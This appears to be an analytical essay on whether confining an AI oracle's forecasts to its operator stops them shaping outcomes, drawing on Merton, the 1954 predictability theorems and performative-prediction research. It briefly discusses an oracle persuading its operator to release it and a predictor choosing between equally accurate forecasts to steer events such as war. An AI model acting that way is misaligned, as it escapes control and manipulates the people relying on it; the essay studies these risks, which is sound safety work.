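# Whether acting on secret forecasts still lets a predictor shape outcomes

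## Forecasts that change what they predict, and the proposal to tell only the operator

*Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper on how to control AI oracles, defines an Oracle AI as one "that does not act in the world except by answering questions". This restriction is appealing because a machine that may one day be far more capable than its makers seems safer if it cannot move money or run machinery. The operator is the person or organization, such as a company or government department, that asks the questions and receives the answers.

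Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even if an AI is perfectly confined and can only answer questions, "the AI can affect the world through its answers". Their chief worry is that a clever oracle might talk its operator into releasing it. A simpler problem can arise even if the oracle isn't clever. People may hear a forecast of what they will do and act on it, and the forecast then becomes one of the causes of the event. Human forecasters, including intelligence services, have always had this problem. One remedy is to tell only the operator, which works well against one kind of influence but leaves several others in place.

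### The bank run and the warning

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the problem its usual name and its best-known example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagines a bank that is flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Much of the bank's money is in assets it could sell quickly, but no bank can pay all its depositors at once. The bank was solvent and would have lasted for years, but it fails because enough depositors believe the rumour and try to withdraw their money.

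He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that provokes new behaviour, which then makes the account true. He thought this happened only in human affairs, because predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit. He also noticed that the process makes the evidence misleading, since whoever started the rumour can point to the ruined bank as proof that he was right from the beginning.

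Later writers use the term more loosely, as this section does, for any prediction that comes true at least partly because somebody believed it, even if it did not start out false. Rubi and Johannes, who wrote about oracles while on SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, describe a widely trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Either forecast would prove correct, so the oracle cannot choose between them on accuracy.

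A self-defeating prediction, by contrast, fails because people hear it and change course. Merton mentions this type only in a footnote, where he calls it "suicidal prophecy". In the Book of Jonah, God sends Jonah to announce the destruction of Nineveh. Jonah flees because he suspects that the inhabitants will repent and that God will then spare them, which is what happens when he finally delivers the message. Had he kept quiet, the prophecy would have come true and the city would have been destroyed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) also describes self-defeating predictions as useful, since users who ask an oracle to identify future dangers want predictions that will negate themselves.

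### How well machines forecast in late 2026

Until recently, machines were too poor at forecasting human affairs for any of this to be urgent. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) now puts the best language models close to the best people on social and political questions, though its author, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that they could not compete. Tournament results support the new view. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI entries. The AI team trailed by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, which Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, could not distinguish from chance, although people still took the top four individual places. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, for the first time, and other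 AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the contest looks only about four months ahead and that its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best.

A third comparison is more disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records. The human forecasts date from 2024, though, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the systems have matched those old forecasts, not superforecasters competing today. The evidence seems to support rough parity on ordinary questions over a few months. It is thinner for conditional questions, which ask what will happen if somebody takes a given step. Those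 questions matter most to decision-makers, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports expert opinion that AI systems still trail top superforecasters on them.

Private customers already buy these forecasts. One founder says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are the quickest to buy. Mantic, a British startup, supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government. A trader who buys a forecast to beat the market has a reason to keep it secret, even if he isn't worried that it could be self-fulfilling.

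### The argument for secrecy

Suppose an operator reads the oracle's answer but withholds it from the affected people, those whose behaviour makes up or determines the predicted event. This is a confined forecast, close to what economists call a private prediction. There is a short argument that confinement removes the forecast's influence.

1. A forecast alters a social event only by altering the beliefs of the affected people.
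2. A confined forecast does not alter those beliefs.
3. So a confined forecast does not alter the event.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the premises are plausible. The contrast with the comet supports the first, since a sentence can move prices or empty a bank only when people take it in. Rubi and Johannes make a similar point when they call other agents "necessary intermediaries" between a prediction and the world, though "other agents" is a wider class than the affected people. The second premise seems true by definition, as long as the forecast stays secret.

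Telling only the operator does prevent the bank run. Suppose an oracle had told one person that the Last National Bank would fail, and that person had put the note in a drawer. The steelworkers would have stayed at work until Saturday, and the bank would have opened as usual on Thursday. The forecast was false when the oracle gave it, and without a run it would have stayed false. The same holds wherever the damage comes from a crowd reacting to an announcement, as in a market panic.

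The second benefit of keeping a forecast from the public is that the forecaster doesn't have to find a number that allows for its own effect. A small simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrates this. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers react to published forecasts. If nobody sees the forecast, each company earns a fixed amount. If the public sees it, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody saw the forecast. If the public sees a forecast of 6, the company earns 4.2 plus 3.6, which is 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. The only correct public forecast is 10.5, because the company then earns 4.2 plus 6.3. If the public doesn't see the forecast, the correct forecast is 6.

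In the stock-market case, too, telling only the operator would leave one correct answer where publication allowed two. A predictor with a motive to steer outcomes could then no longer choose between them. If forecasts have no effect on events, a long run of correct ones is also a sign of skill, which restores the evidence that Merton thought the process spoiled.

The closest published design to this proposal, Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle", goes further by hiding the scored answers from the operator as well as from the public. In a small, random share of cases, no human reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the event, scores the answer and gives the reward. In all other cases people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. The oracle therefore does best by forecasting a world in which its answer stays unread. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that in a second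 design, where the operator always sees the answer, the outcome may depend on that answer. Hiding answers from operators is also hard to keep up. Rubi and Johannes expect that people who want an answer and don't get it will ask the question again in other words, and that what they then learn will affect the outcome the automatic system is waiting to score.

### Laius and the trouble with the first premise

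Operators ask questions because they intend to act on the answers. If an oracle tells a minister in confidence that a bank will fail, the forecast is useful to him only if he can prevent the failure or prepare for it. If he prevents it, the forecast has changed the outcome even though only he heard it, so the third step of the argument is false. This is the good case, in which the warning is both secret and useful.

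The story of Oedipus is the bad case. Laius, king of Thebes, learns from a prophecy that his son will kill him, so he abandons the newborn to die, but others find the boy and raise him. As a young man, Oedipus hears a prophecy that he will kill his father and marry his mother. Believing his foster parents are his real ones, he leaves home to protect them. On his travels he kills Laius in a fight, not knowing who he is, and later marries Laius's widow, who is Oedipus's mother.

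In this story, each prophecy reaches a man who can act on it, and each man acts to prevent what he has heard. The infant Oedipus knew nothing of the first prophecy, but his ignorance did not protect him, since he could kill his father unawares only because Laius had sent him away. The philosopher Karl Popper drew on the story when he named the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology*, lists this term among the later names for Merton's concept. One of the standard labels for the problem therefore comes from a story in which there is no public reaction to a forecast.

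The story of Laius is a myth, so it shows how a private forecast could bring about its own fulfilment but is no evidence that any forecast has done so. A defender of secrecy can also fairly object that if the killing was bound to happen whatever Laius did, the prophecy made no difference to it. But Merton describes a case from American history with much the same structure. White trade unionists expected Black workers to break strikes, and so kept them out of the unions. After the First World War, thousands of these workers, unemployed and shut out of a large range of jobs, took work from employers facing strikes. Merton's evidence that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, and not the reverse, is that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had since admitted Black members. He gives no figures, so this is suggestive at best. The unionists' expectation was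 also no secret, but the mechanism he describes would have worked just as well if they had kept it secret, because it required only that the excluded workers be out of work, not that they hear or believe the prediction.

The defender has a better reply, which is that Laius was himself one of the affected people, since his conduct helped to determine the event, and so the forecast was never confined. This is correct, but it removes most of the argument's scope. If "affected people" covers only those whose behaviour makes up the event, such as the depositors in the bank or the workers who crossed the picket line, then the first premise is false, because a forecast can change what those people do through someone else who has power over them. If the phrase covers everyone whose conduct helps to determine the event, then an operator with any power over the matter is one of them, and the second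 premise fails as soon as the operator reads the answer and believes it. Both premises hold together only for an operator who cannot or will not affect the event. A private citizen curious about a foreign election might qualify, but a government that asks about its own economy would not, and neither would a fund large enough to move the prices it asks about.

A confined forecast may affect the event even if the operator does nothing, because the operator's decision is only one of four routes by which the forecast, or the forecaster behind it, can have an effect. The operator can act on the forecast, as Laius did (decision). Observers who never see the forecast can infer it from the operator's behavior (inference). Somebody can leak the forecast, or the operator can release it later (disclosure). Finally, people can change what they do because they know or suspect that the operator has a forecaster,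 whatever its answers are (known existence).

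## What makes a prediction private

A forecast can be private because nobody has published it or because nobody is using it. Often both are true, since an economist who works out next year's wheat price and tells no one usually can't move the price. But an operator can keep a forecast from everyone else and still act on it. The claim that private forecasts are harmless comes from economists who were thinking about publication, and it is true only of forecasts that nobody uses.

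### Morgenstern's objection and the 1954 theorem

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 book that economic forecasting was impossible, partly because the economy is too complex to follow regular patterns. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in *Performative Prediction* (2023), he also held that a forecast published with authority causes economic activity of its own, which changes the outcome and makes the forecast wrong. Better statistics could not solve this problem, because people would also react to any correction the forecaster published.

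Morgenstern illustrated the regress with Sherlock Holmes, who is trying to escape from Moriarty by train. If Holmes rides to Dover, Moriarty will catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. Moriarty can work that out, so perhaps Holmes should go on to Dover after all, and the reasoning has no natural end. Each man acts on a forecast he makes in his head and doesn't publish, but the debate that followed was about public forecasts.

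Two papers in 1954 answered Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts. All three argued that a forecaster can in principle publish a figure that already allows for the public's reaction. This self-consistent forecast equals the outcome it helps to produce, as the forecast of 10.5 did for Armstrong and O'Rourke's fictional company. Such a forecast must exist if the outcome has a lowest and a highest possible value and responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

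Suppose a published forecast P of a candidate's share of the vote leads to an actual share R(P), with both between 0 and 1. The forecast is correct if the gap R(P) − P is zero. The gap is at least zero when P is 0 and at most zero when P is 1, because a share of the vote cannot fall below 0 or exceed 1. If R is continuous, the gap changes without jumps as P goes from 0 to 1, so it must be zero for at least one value of P. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's version as a drawing exercise in which anyone who draws R from the left edge of a square to the right without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. The general result is Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

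The theorem shows that a correct figure exists, whether or not the forecaster could reach it by trial and error. The philosopher Roger Buck missed this in 1963. He thought a correct public forecast was possible if repeatedly adjusting it for the public's last reaction would eventually make it accurate. Grunberg and Modigliani's reply, *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), calls this a tempting mistake. For example, suppose drivers avoid whichever of two roads they expect to be busy, so that if the forecast share on the coast road is P, the actual share is 1 − P. A forecast of 20% produces 80%, and correcting the forecast to 80% produces 20%, so the corrections never settle. But a forecast of 50% is correct because it produces 50%.

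The continuity condition is more restrictive than it looks. In *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, Harel (2026) points out that in a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values, so it can only change in jumps. If any forecast of 50% or less brought her six votes out of sympathy, and any higher forecast brought her only four, no forecast would be correct. Demand for goods can jump as well, which is why shops charge $39.99 and not $40. Holmes's choice between two stations also has no middle value, and he wants any forecast of his movements to fail. Harel concludes that the theorem doesn't guarantee a correct public forecast in such cases, but one may still exist, so each case has to be checked.

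Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that under uncertainty a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Even where a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may never find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster has to know how far people will believe the forecast, because the correct figure depends on their degree of belief. In the company example, the public's reaction added 60% of the forecast to a fixed 4.2, so the correct forecast was 10.5. If a more sceptical public added only 40%, the correct forecast would be 7.

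A secret forecast seems unable to affect the outcome, and the 1954 theory assumes that it can't. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's restatement, private predictions "have no causal powers", whereas public ones can change events. In a passage that Harel quotes, the 1954 paper says that to predict privately, a forecaster must be able to find out, from outside the system, how people form their expectations and "how the agents act in response to given expectations". In Palacio-Vera's summary of the model, the correct private forecast is the solution to the equations that describe a market. The price depends on the published forecast and not on any private one, because nobody in the model reads a private forecast.

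### Dissemination and employment

Philosophers, meanwhile, tried to define a "reflexive" prediction, roughly one that affects what it predicts. Buck's example was a self-defeating one, in which wheat growers hear a forecast of a glut and plant less. Harel quotes the four conditions that Buck set for a reflexive prediction, which in plainer words are these:

1. The forecast would have changed from true to false, or from false to true, if its "dissemination status" (public or private) had been different.
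2. That status was causally necessary for the people involved to hold the beliefs that influenced what they did.
3. People believed the forecast and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
4. Something about the status or its effects was abnormal, or at least unexpected.

In 1973 another philosopher, Romanos, offered a simpler definition, in which a prediction is reflexive if the way someone formulates and spreads it helps cause it to come out true or false. Kopec's *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (2011) also emphasizes spreading but distinguishes strong from weak reflexivity. A prediction is strongly reflexive if spreading it in a certain way is enough to switch it from false to true or from true to false, and weakly reflexive if spreading it changes the probability of the predicted event.

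In Kopec's example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes in an election, and the ten remaining undecided voters will each decide by tossing a coin. If nobody hears a forecast, Jones wins only if all ten coins land in his favour, a chance of 1 in 1,024. Suppose instead that an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for him. Jones then leads by nine, and his chance of winning rises to 1,023 in 1,024. On the strong definition the broadcast still doesn't count, because Smith could win.

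The weak definition suits real events, which nearly always involve some chance. It also suggests measuring a forecast's influence, or performative effect, by how much giving that forecast instead of another changes the probability of the event.

King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, start from how people use a prediction. They call this employment, meaning any reliance on the prediction, and write that "without employment, a prediction is inert." A police captain employs a crime forecast when she sends out patrols. A planner employs one by feeding it into another calculation, and a teacher may employ one simply by coming to expect a pupil to do well. Publishing a forecast is only one of many ways to employ it. Their standard example is an experiment in which researchers gave predictions about pupils only to the teachers.

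Their full definition of a self-fulfilling prediction has four conditions. First, somebody must treat the prediction as credible, whether because of good evidence, the predictor's reputation, wishful thinking or the lack of any other prediction. Second, somebody must use it. Third, the system that the prediction is about must be sensitive to that use. Fourth, the predicted outcome must come about because of that use. A prediction that meets the first three conditions is reflexive, and the fourth makes it self-fulfilling.

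King and Mertens count a prediction as self-fulfilling even if the event would have happened anyway, just as a careless bonfire is the cause of a forest fire even if lightning was about to start one. Kopec's account excludes such predictions, so it seems the right one for measuring how much control a predictor has over whether an event happens. A forecast that doesn't change the event's probability gives the predictor no such control.

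Employment, though, better explains how a prediction influences outcomes, as one of Kopec's own examples shows. Kopec treats a prediction as an abstract claim that people can express in many ways, from saying it aloud to designing an institution around it. Placing a new pupil in a reading group for poor performers, for instance, expresses the claim that she will be a poor performer, so a teacher could disseminate a prediction without saying anything. Kopec adds that the placement expresses this only to people who know what the group is for. If only the teacher knows, the placement expresses the prediction to nobody else, but the child still gets easier books and slower lessons, and she may well end the year a weaker reader than she would have been.

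### Four test cases

Suppose a minister asks an oracle whether a bank will fail. What happens to the answer could take at least four forms.

| What happens to the forecast | Who has heard it | Who relies on it | Effect on the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed and unread | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| Read and ignored | The minister | Nobody | None |
| Read and acted on in secret | The minister | The minister | Possibly large |
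| Published and disbelieved | Everybody | Nobody | Usually none |

Who has heard the forecast isn't enough to show whether it affects the outcome. The minister, or even the whole country, can hear it without any effect on the bank.

A sealed answer is inert under either kind of definition. The unread answers of Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle are an example. People who know that a sealed answer exists may behave differently, but they would do so whatever its content. An answer is unread only if machines don't read it either. King and Mertens point out that a prediction can be used completely automatically, so a forecast that no person ever sees is already in use if a computer relies on it to approve loans.

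People ignore the forecasts they read less often than it seems, because expecting an outcome can influence their later decisions. Someone has ignored a forecast only if they would have acted the same way whatever it said. Even doing nothing can be a response. Suppose a minister plans to lend a bank money, but cancels the loan after reading a forecast that the bank will survive. To a bystander, he seems to have ignored the forecast, but if the bank needed the loan, it will fail because he relied on the forecast.

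The important case is a forecast that the minister acts on in secret, by arranging a loan that saves the bank. King and Mertens treat this as an ordinary reflexive prediction that defeats itself. Whether Buck can count it as reflexive depends on what he means by "private", which is ambiguous in the same way as "affected people" in the argument for secrecy. If he means unpublished, his contrast between public and private can't explain the rescue. If he means unknown to the relevant agents, as Harel also explains the word, the forecast stopped being private when the minister read it.

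Kopec's weak definition gives the right answer here, since handing a note to one person is a way of disseminating a prediction, and it changed the bank's chances. But on this reading, a secret prediction is still disseminated, to an audience of one. The definition is also harder to apply if the minister worked out the forecast himself, because then nobody told anyone about it. Romanos did allow that a person might make a prediction only in his own mind, so a defender could call the minister's private thought a mode of dissemination. It is more natural to say that the minister used his own forecast, and King and Mertens explicitly allow the predictor and the user to be the same person.

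If the newspapers print the forecast but nobody believes it, the depositors leave their money where it is. Harel uses this possibility to argue against Buck that what matters is whether the relevant people believe a prediction, and they may change their minds long after it is published. Publication can occasionally affect the outcome without anyone believing the prediction. Harel imagines a scholar who predicts how many articles a group of journals will publish, and whose own article in one of them brings the total up to the predicted number. Harel would exclude such cases because nobody reacted to the prediction's content. King and Mertens would probably include this one, since publishing a prediction is a way of employing it.

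A more serious exception is the depositor who thinks the bank is sound but suspects that others will believe the report. He has a good reason to withdraw his money before they do. Confining the report prevents this, just as it prevents an ordinary bank run.

### Onlookers and operators

An economist might object that this criticism is unfair to the 1954 papers, because Grunberg and Modigliani had in mind an onlooker who studies a market but cannot move it, and such an onlooker's unpublished forecast has no effect. That reading seems correct. It fits a model in which the forecaster stands outside the market, and Harel notes that the two economists assumed perfect private prediction to isolate the effect of publishing. They thought the main difficulty in social forecasting was getting the private forecast right. Their argument did not require them to ask what a powerful reader might do with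 that forecast.

An operator who asks for a prediction in order to act on it doesn't fit this assumption. Ludwig von Mises makes the same point in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* about the customers of soothsayers, who often want to avoid the bad events that the soothsayers foretell.

In one of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's own examples, a forecast influences behavior without being published, because a powerful party acts on it. A digital platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it even without seeing the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner accordingly write that in machine learning, a model's predictions about individuals can change what those individuals do. Their remark that private predictions lack causal powers is best read as a report of what the earlier economists assumed.

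The 1954 notation can also describe a secret forecast. Let a(P) be what the operator does after reading the forecast P. If the outcome depends on what he does, it also depends on P through a response function R(P), even though the public never hears the forecast. R is flat, meaning that every forecast leads to the same outcome, if the operator would do the same thing whatever he read or if nothing he could do would make a difference. The onlooker's forecast doesn't affect the outcome because he has no power to change it. R has a slope or a jump when the operator has that power and uses the forecast.

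A forecaster who privately tells someone able to act on the forecast must still find a figure that allows for its own effect, which secrecy was supposed to make unnecessary. Suppose a minister will lend to a bank if the forecast puts its risk of failure at 50% or more, and that the risk is 10% with the loan and 80% without it. If the forecast is 80%, he lends and the true risk becomes 10%. If the forecast is 10%, he doesn't lend and the true risk is 80%. No other forecast can be correct, because the true risk is always either 10% or 80%. The theorem doesn't help here, because the minister either lends or doesn't, so the risk jumps when the forecast reaches 50%. A large crowd of depositors might respond more smoothly, because some are more nervous than others and a slightly worse forecast would frighten only a few more of them. A correct forecast can therefore be harder to give to one decisive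 reader than to the public.

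## How the operator's own decision carries the forecast into the world

The forecast changed the outcome by leading the minister to rescue the bank. This route is F → A → Y, where each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. F is the forecast the operator reads, A is the action the operator then takes, and Y is the outcome, which equals 1 if the predicted event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

The forecast's influence depends on P(Y = 1 | do(F)), the probability of the event if somebody sets the forecast to a particular value and changes nothing else. The "do" notation, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, distinguishes setting a forecast from observing one. Wars follow forecasts of war more often than forecasts of peace even if nobody reads them, because good forecasters notice troops massing at a border. The conditional probability P(Y = 1 | F) would therefore vary with F even if the forecast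 had no influence. If someone swaps the page on the operator's desk for one with a different number, while the troops stay where they are, any resulting change in the probability is the performative effect.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, use the same notation for predictions about individuals. In one of their examples, a lender charges higher interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. This can happen even if borrowers never see the prediction, because they still pay the higher rate. The paper also shows that such an effect often can't be detected from past records. If a lender's model always gives the same prediction for the same kind of borrower, the lender's records contain no similar borrowers with different predictions to compare.

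Suppose the forecast can reach the outcome only through a choice between acting (A = 1) and not acting (A = 0). Then the probability of the event is an average over the two actions:

P(Y = 1 | do(F)) = P(A = 1 | do(F)) × P(Y = 1 | A = 1) + P(A = 0 | do(F)) × P(Y = 1 | A = 0)

Replacing one forecast with another therefore changes the probability of the event by how much the replacement changes the chance that the operator acts, multiplied by how much acting changes the chance of the event. This is true even if only the operator sees the forecast.

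### A government with a threshold

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government asks an oracle how likely a neighbouring state is to attack within a month. Only the cabinet ever learns the answer. The government mobilises its army if the forecast is 25% or more. This rule is reasonable if mobilising costs a quarter of the damage it would prevent in an attack and does not affect whether the attack comes. In both of the following cases, mobilising does affect whether the attack comes.

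| | Risk without mobilisation | Risk with mobilisation | Correct single forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: mobilising deters | 40% | 10% | None |
| Case B: mobilising provokes | 10% | 95% | 10% and 95% |

In Case A, the rival attacks only if it expects an easy victory. The risk of attack is 40% if the army stays in barracks, but a forecast of 40% makes the government mobilise, which lowers the risk to 10%. A forecast of 10% would also be wrong, because the army would then stay in barracks. As with the minister's loan, no forecast is correct. The least inaccurate forecast is 25%, which triggers mobilisation and is 15 points too high.

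As with the two roads, correcting the forecast after each result doesn't help, because the oracle would alternate forever between 40% and 10%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes a system whose predictions alternate in the same way when retrained after each round. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who picks at random among several forecasts can still be right on average.

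In Case B, the rival sees mobilisation as preparation for an invasion and strikes first. If the predictor forecasts a 10% risk of war, the government does nothing and the risk is 10%. If it forecasts 95%, the government mobilises and the risk is 95%. Only these two forecasts are correct. A predictor whose only goal is to be correct has no reason to prefer either, yet its choice decides between probable peace and almost certain war. If war followed the 95% forecast, an inquiry would find that the predictor had given an accurate warning.

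The rival responds to troops in both cases, and it would respond in the same way if the government had mobilised on a whim. A bank run, by contrast, happens only if depositors hear the rumour. Raising the secret forecast from 24% to 25% lowers the risk of attack by 30 points in Case A and raises it by 85 points in Case B. The effect doesn't depend on the cabinet following its rule mechanically. If a higher forecast only raised the chance of mobilisation from 20% to 70%, the risk in Case B would still rise by 42.5 points, half as much as before.

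A sensible government that knew both risks in Case B would usually not mobilise. The risk of attack is 9.5 times as high with mobilisation, so even if mobilising had no other drawbacks, it would make sense only if an attack that caught the country unprepared were more than 9.5 times as bad as one it was ready for. But a single forecast of 95% doesn't include both risks, so a cabinet that reads it will probably assume that the attack is coming whatever it does and that it had better be ready.

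### Why a crowd can respond more smoothly than a cabinet

The 1954 theorem doesn't guarantee a correct forecast in Case A, because the risk jumps from 40% to 10% at the cabinet's threshold.

Now suppose that 10,000 local militias, instead of a cabinet, act on a published forecast. Their thresholds for mobilising are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and each militia that mobilises lowers the risk by an equal share of the 30 points. Each militia decides as abruptly as the cabinet did, but its decision moves the risk by only 0.003 points, so the total response is almost perfectly smooth. A forecast of about 30.8% is now correct, because it leads 30.8% of the militias to mobilise, which lowers the risk by about 9.2 points, from 40% to 30.8%.

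Averaging smooths the response only because the thresholds differ. If every militia followed the same manual and mobilised at 25%, the crowd would jump exactly as the cabinet does. Some indirect evidence suggests that real crowds are smoother than simple models imply. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) considers people who can adjust their behaviour to get past a known cutoff, such as the credit score a lender requires. The standard model assumes that everyone calculates perfectly whether the effort is worthwhile. It predicts a sharp break in the distribution of scores at the cutoff, which doesn't match the observed distribution. But this evidence is about responses to a rule, and people may respond to forecasts differently.

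A decision-maker who uses a cutoff changes course abruptly when the forecast crosses it, and there is no crowd of people with varied responses to average out the jump. Farina and Perdomo write that jumps are common in practice for this reason, and give the example of schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed level.

A single operator can respond smoothly by acting in degrees. Suppose the government mobilises nobody at a forecast of 20%, half the army at 25% and the whole army at 30%, with proportionate steps between, and that the risk changes in proportion to the share mobilised. In Case A, a forecast of 25% is then correct, because mobilising half the army lowers the risk from 40% to 25%. In Case B, forecasts of 10% and 95% are still correct, and the gradual rule adds a third at about 21%. A smooth response ensures that a correct forecast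 exists, but it can still leave the predictor several to choose from.

A public forecast can have the same problem. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a bank run. Because readers react to the forecast, 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. They also show that there is exactly one correct forecast if changing the forecast always changes the probability of the event by less than some fixed fraction of that change. A cabinet that mobilises at a threshold violates this condition, because a tiny change in the forecast at the threshold produces the whole effect of mobilisation.

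The errors are also larger in the secret example than in the newspaper's. Under the formula that Oesterheld and colleagues use for the bank, no forecast misses the resulting probability by more than about eight points. In Case B, a forecast of 25% misses by 70 points. The examples show that replacing many readers with one can turn a small error into a very large one, but both are invented, so they can't establish that secret forecasts are generally worse.

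### A forecast for each action

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) offers a remedy and introduces it with a deliberately simple example about Covid-19. Policymakers order social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half. Distancing always leads to few infections, and without it there are always many. Any single forecast is therefore wrong, for the same reason as in Case A. The example would still work if only the policymakers saw the forecast, because their order is what changes the number of infections. The outcomes don't have to be certain either. A later version, *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026), puts the probability of the event at 80% without intervention and 25% with it,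 and again no single forecast is correct.

Their remedy is a conditional forecast, which gives a separate forecast for each action the operator might take. In the Covid example, the correct conditional forecast is many infections without distancing and few with it. In Case A it is 40% without mobilisation and 10% with it, and in Case B it is 10% without and 95% with. These forecasts stay correct whatever the government decides, because each already includes the effect of the action it describes. Boeken and colleagues compare this with the climate projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which give future temperatures under different emissions scenarios.

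They mention another approach, from a study of Covid-19 in Germany and Poland whose forecasts covered such short periods that new health measures would have had little time to affect the numbers. This avoids the problem by forecasting only what it is too late to change, so it doesn't help a government that wants to prevent an attack.

Conditional forecasts help most in Case B. A predictor limited to a single number could truthfully give either 10% or 95%, but only one pair of forecasts, one for each action, is correct. A predictor that is truthful about both actions can therefore no longer choose between peace and war. The government can also see that mobilising makes war likely.

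When will a correct conditional forecast exist? Boeken and colleagues' first theorem answers this with a condition they call forecast-invariance:

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

Once we know the operator's action A, the content of the forecast F makes no further difference to the probability of the outcome Y. This holds if A separates F from Y in a causal diagram, meaning that every path of influence from F to Y passes through A. The theorem is that this separation is necessary and sufficient for a correct conditional forecast to exist for every set of probabilities that fits the diagram.

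One half of the proof covers the case where the action A separates the forecast F from the outcome Y. The risk under each action is then the same whatever the forecaster reports, so reporting those risks is correct.

The other half of the theorem shows that any path from the forecast to the outcome that bypasses the action makes it possible to construct a case with no correct forecast. Suppose a rival reads the government's conditional forecast before acting. Whether or not the government mobilises, the rival attacks with a probability of 10% if either of the forecast's two numbers is 95%, and with a probability of 95% otherwise. Any forecast that includes 95% is wrong because the risk is 10%, and any forecast that leaves it out is wrong because the risk is 95%. Real rivals are unlikely to behave this way, but the theorem guarantees a correct forecast only if the diagram rules such rivals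 out.

Separation can also fail without a leak if a hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome. Suppose the cabinet has a spy whom the oracle doesn't know about. If the cabinet mobilises despite a low forecast, the spy has probably reported something alarming, so an attack is more likely than if the cabinet had mobilised because of a high forecast. The probability of attack given mobilisation then varies with the forecast, even though the rival has never seen it. Boeken and colleagues assume in their main results that no such hidden cause exists.

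### Visible troops and leaked papers

The condition still holds when the sight of troops alarms the rival. That alarm comes after the action on the path from forecast to outcome, so the 95% in Case B already includes it. The same is true of allies who send reinforcements when they see the army move, or investors who sell the country's bonds. These reactions are effects of mobilising, so the forecaster has to predict them correctly, which may be hard.

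This works only if A includes everything the forecast leads the operator to do. Suppose a very high forecast makes the government recall its ambassador as well as mobilise, and the recall alarms the rival further. "Mobilise" then covers two actions with different risks, and the forecast influences which one the government takes. Boeken and colleagues allow A to be a list of decisions, so the forecaster could give separate numbers for mobilising with and without the recall. But the number of forecasts doubles with each added yes-or-no decision, so ten decisions require 1,024 forecasts. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

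A leak violates the condition because it gives the rival the forecast itself. Suppose the oracle's conditional forecasts in Case B always leak. If the leaked forecast puts the risk without mobilisation at 25% or more, the rival concludes that the government expects war and becomes more likely to strike first. The actual risk without mobilisation then rises from 10% to 30%, while the risk with mobilisation stays at 95%.

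Compare two conditional forecasts. One gives 10% without mobilisation and 95% with it, and the other gives 30% and 95%. The government takes the action with the lower risk, so it doesn't mobilise in either case. But the risks differ:

- P(attack | no mobilisation, do(forecast of 10% and 95%)) = 10%
- P(attack | no mobilisation, do(forecast of 30% and 95%)) = 30%

Forecast-invariance requires the risk of war to be equal under both forecasts. The government did the same thing both times, but the choice of forecast tripled the risk.

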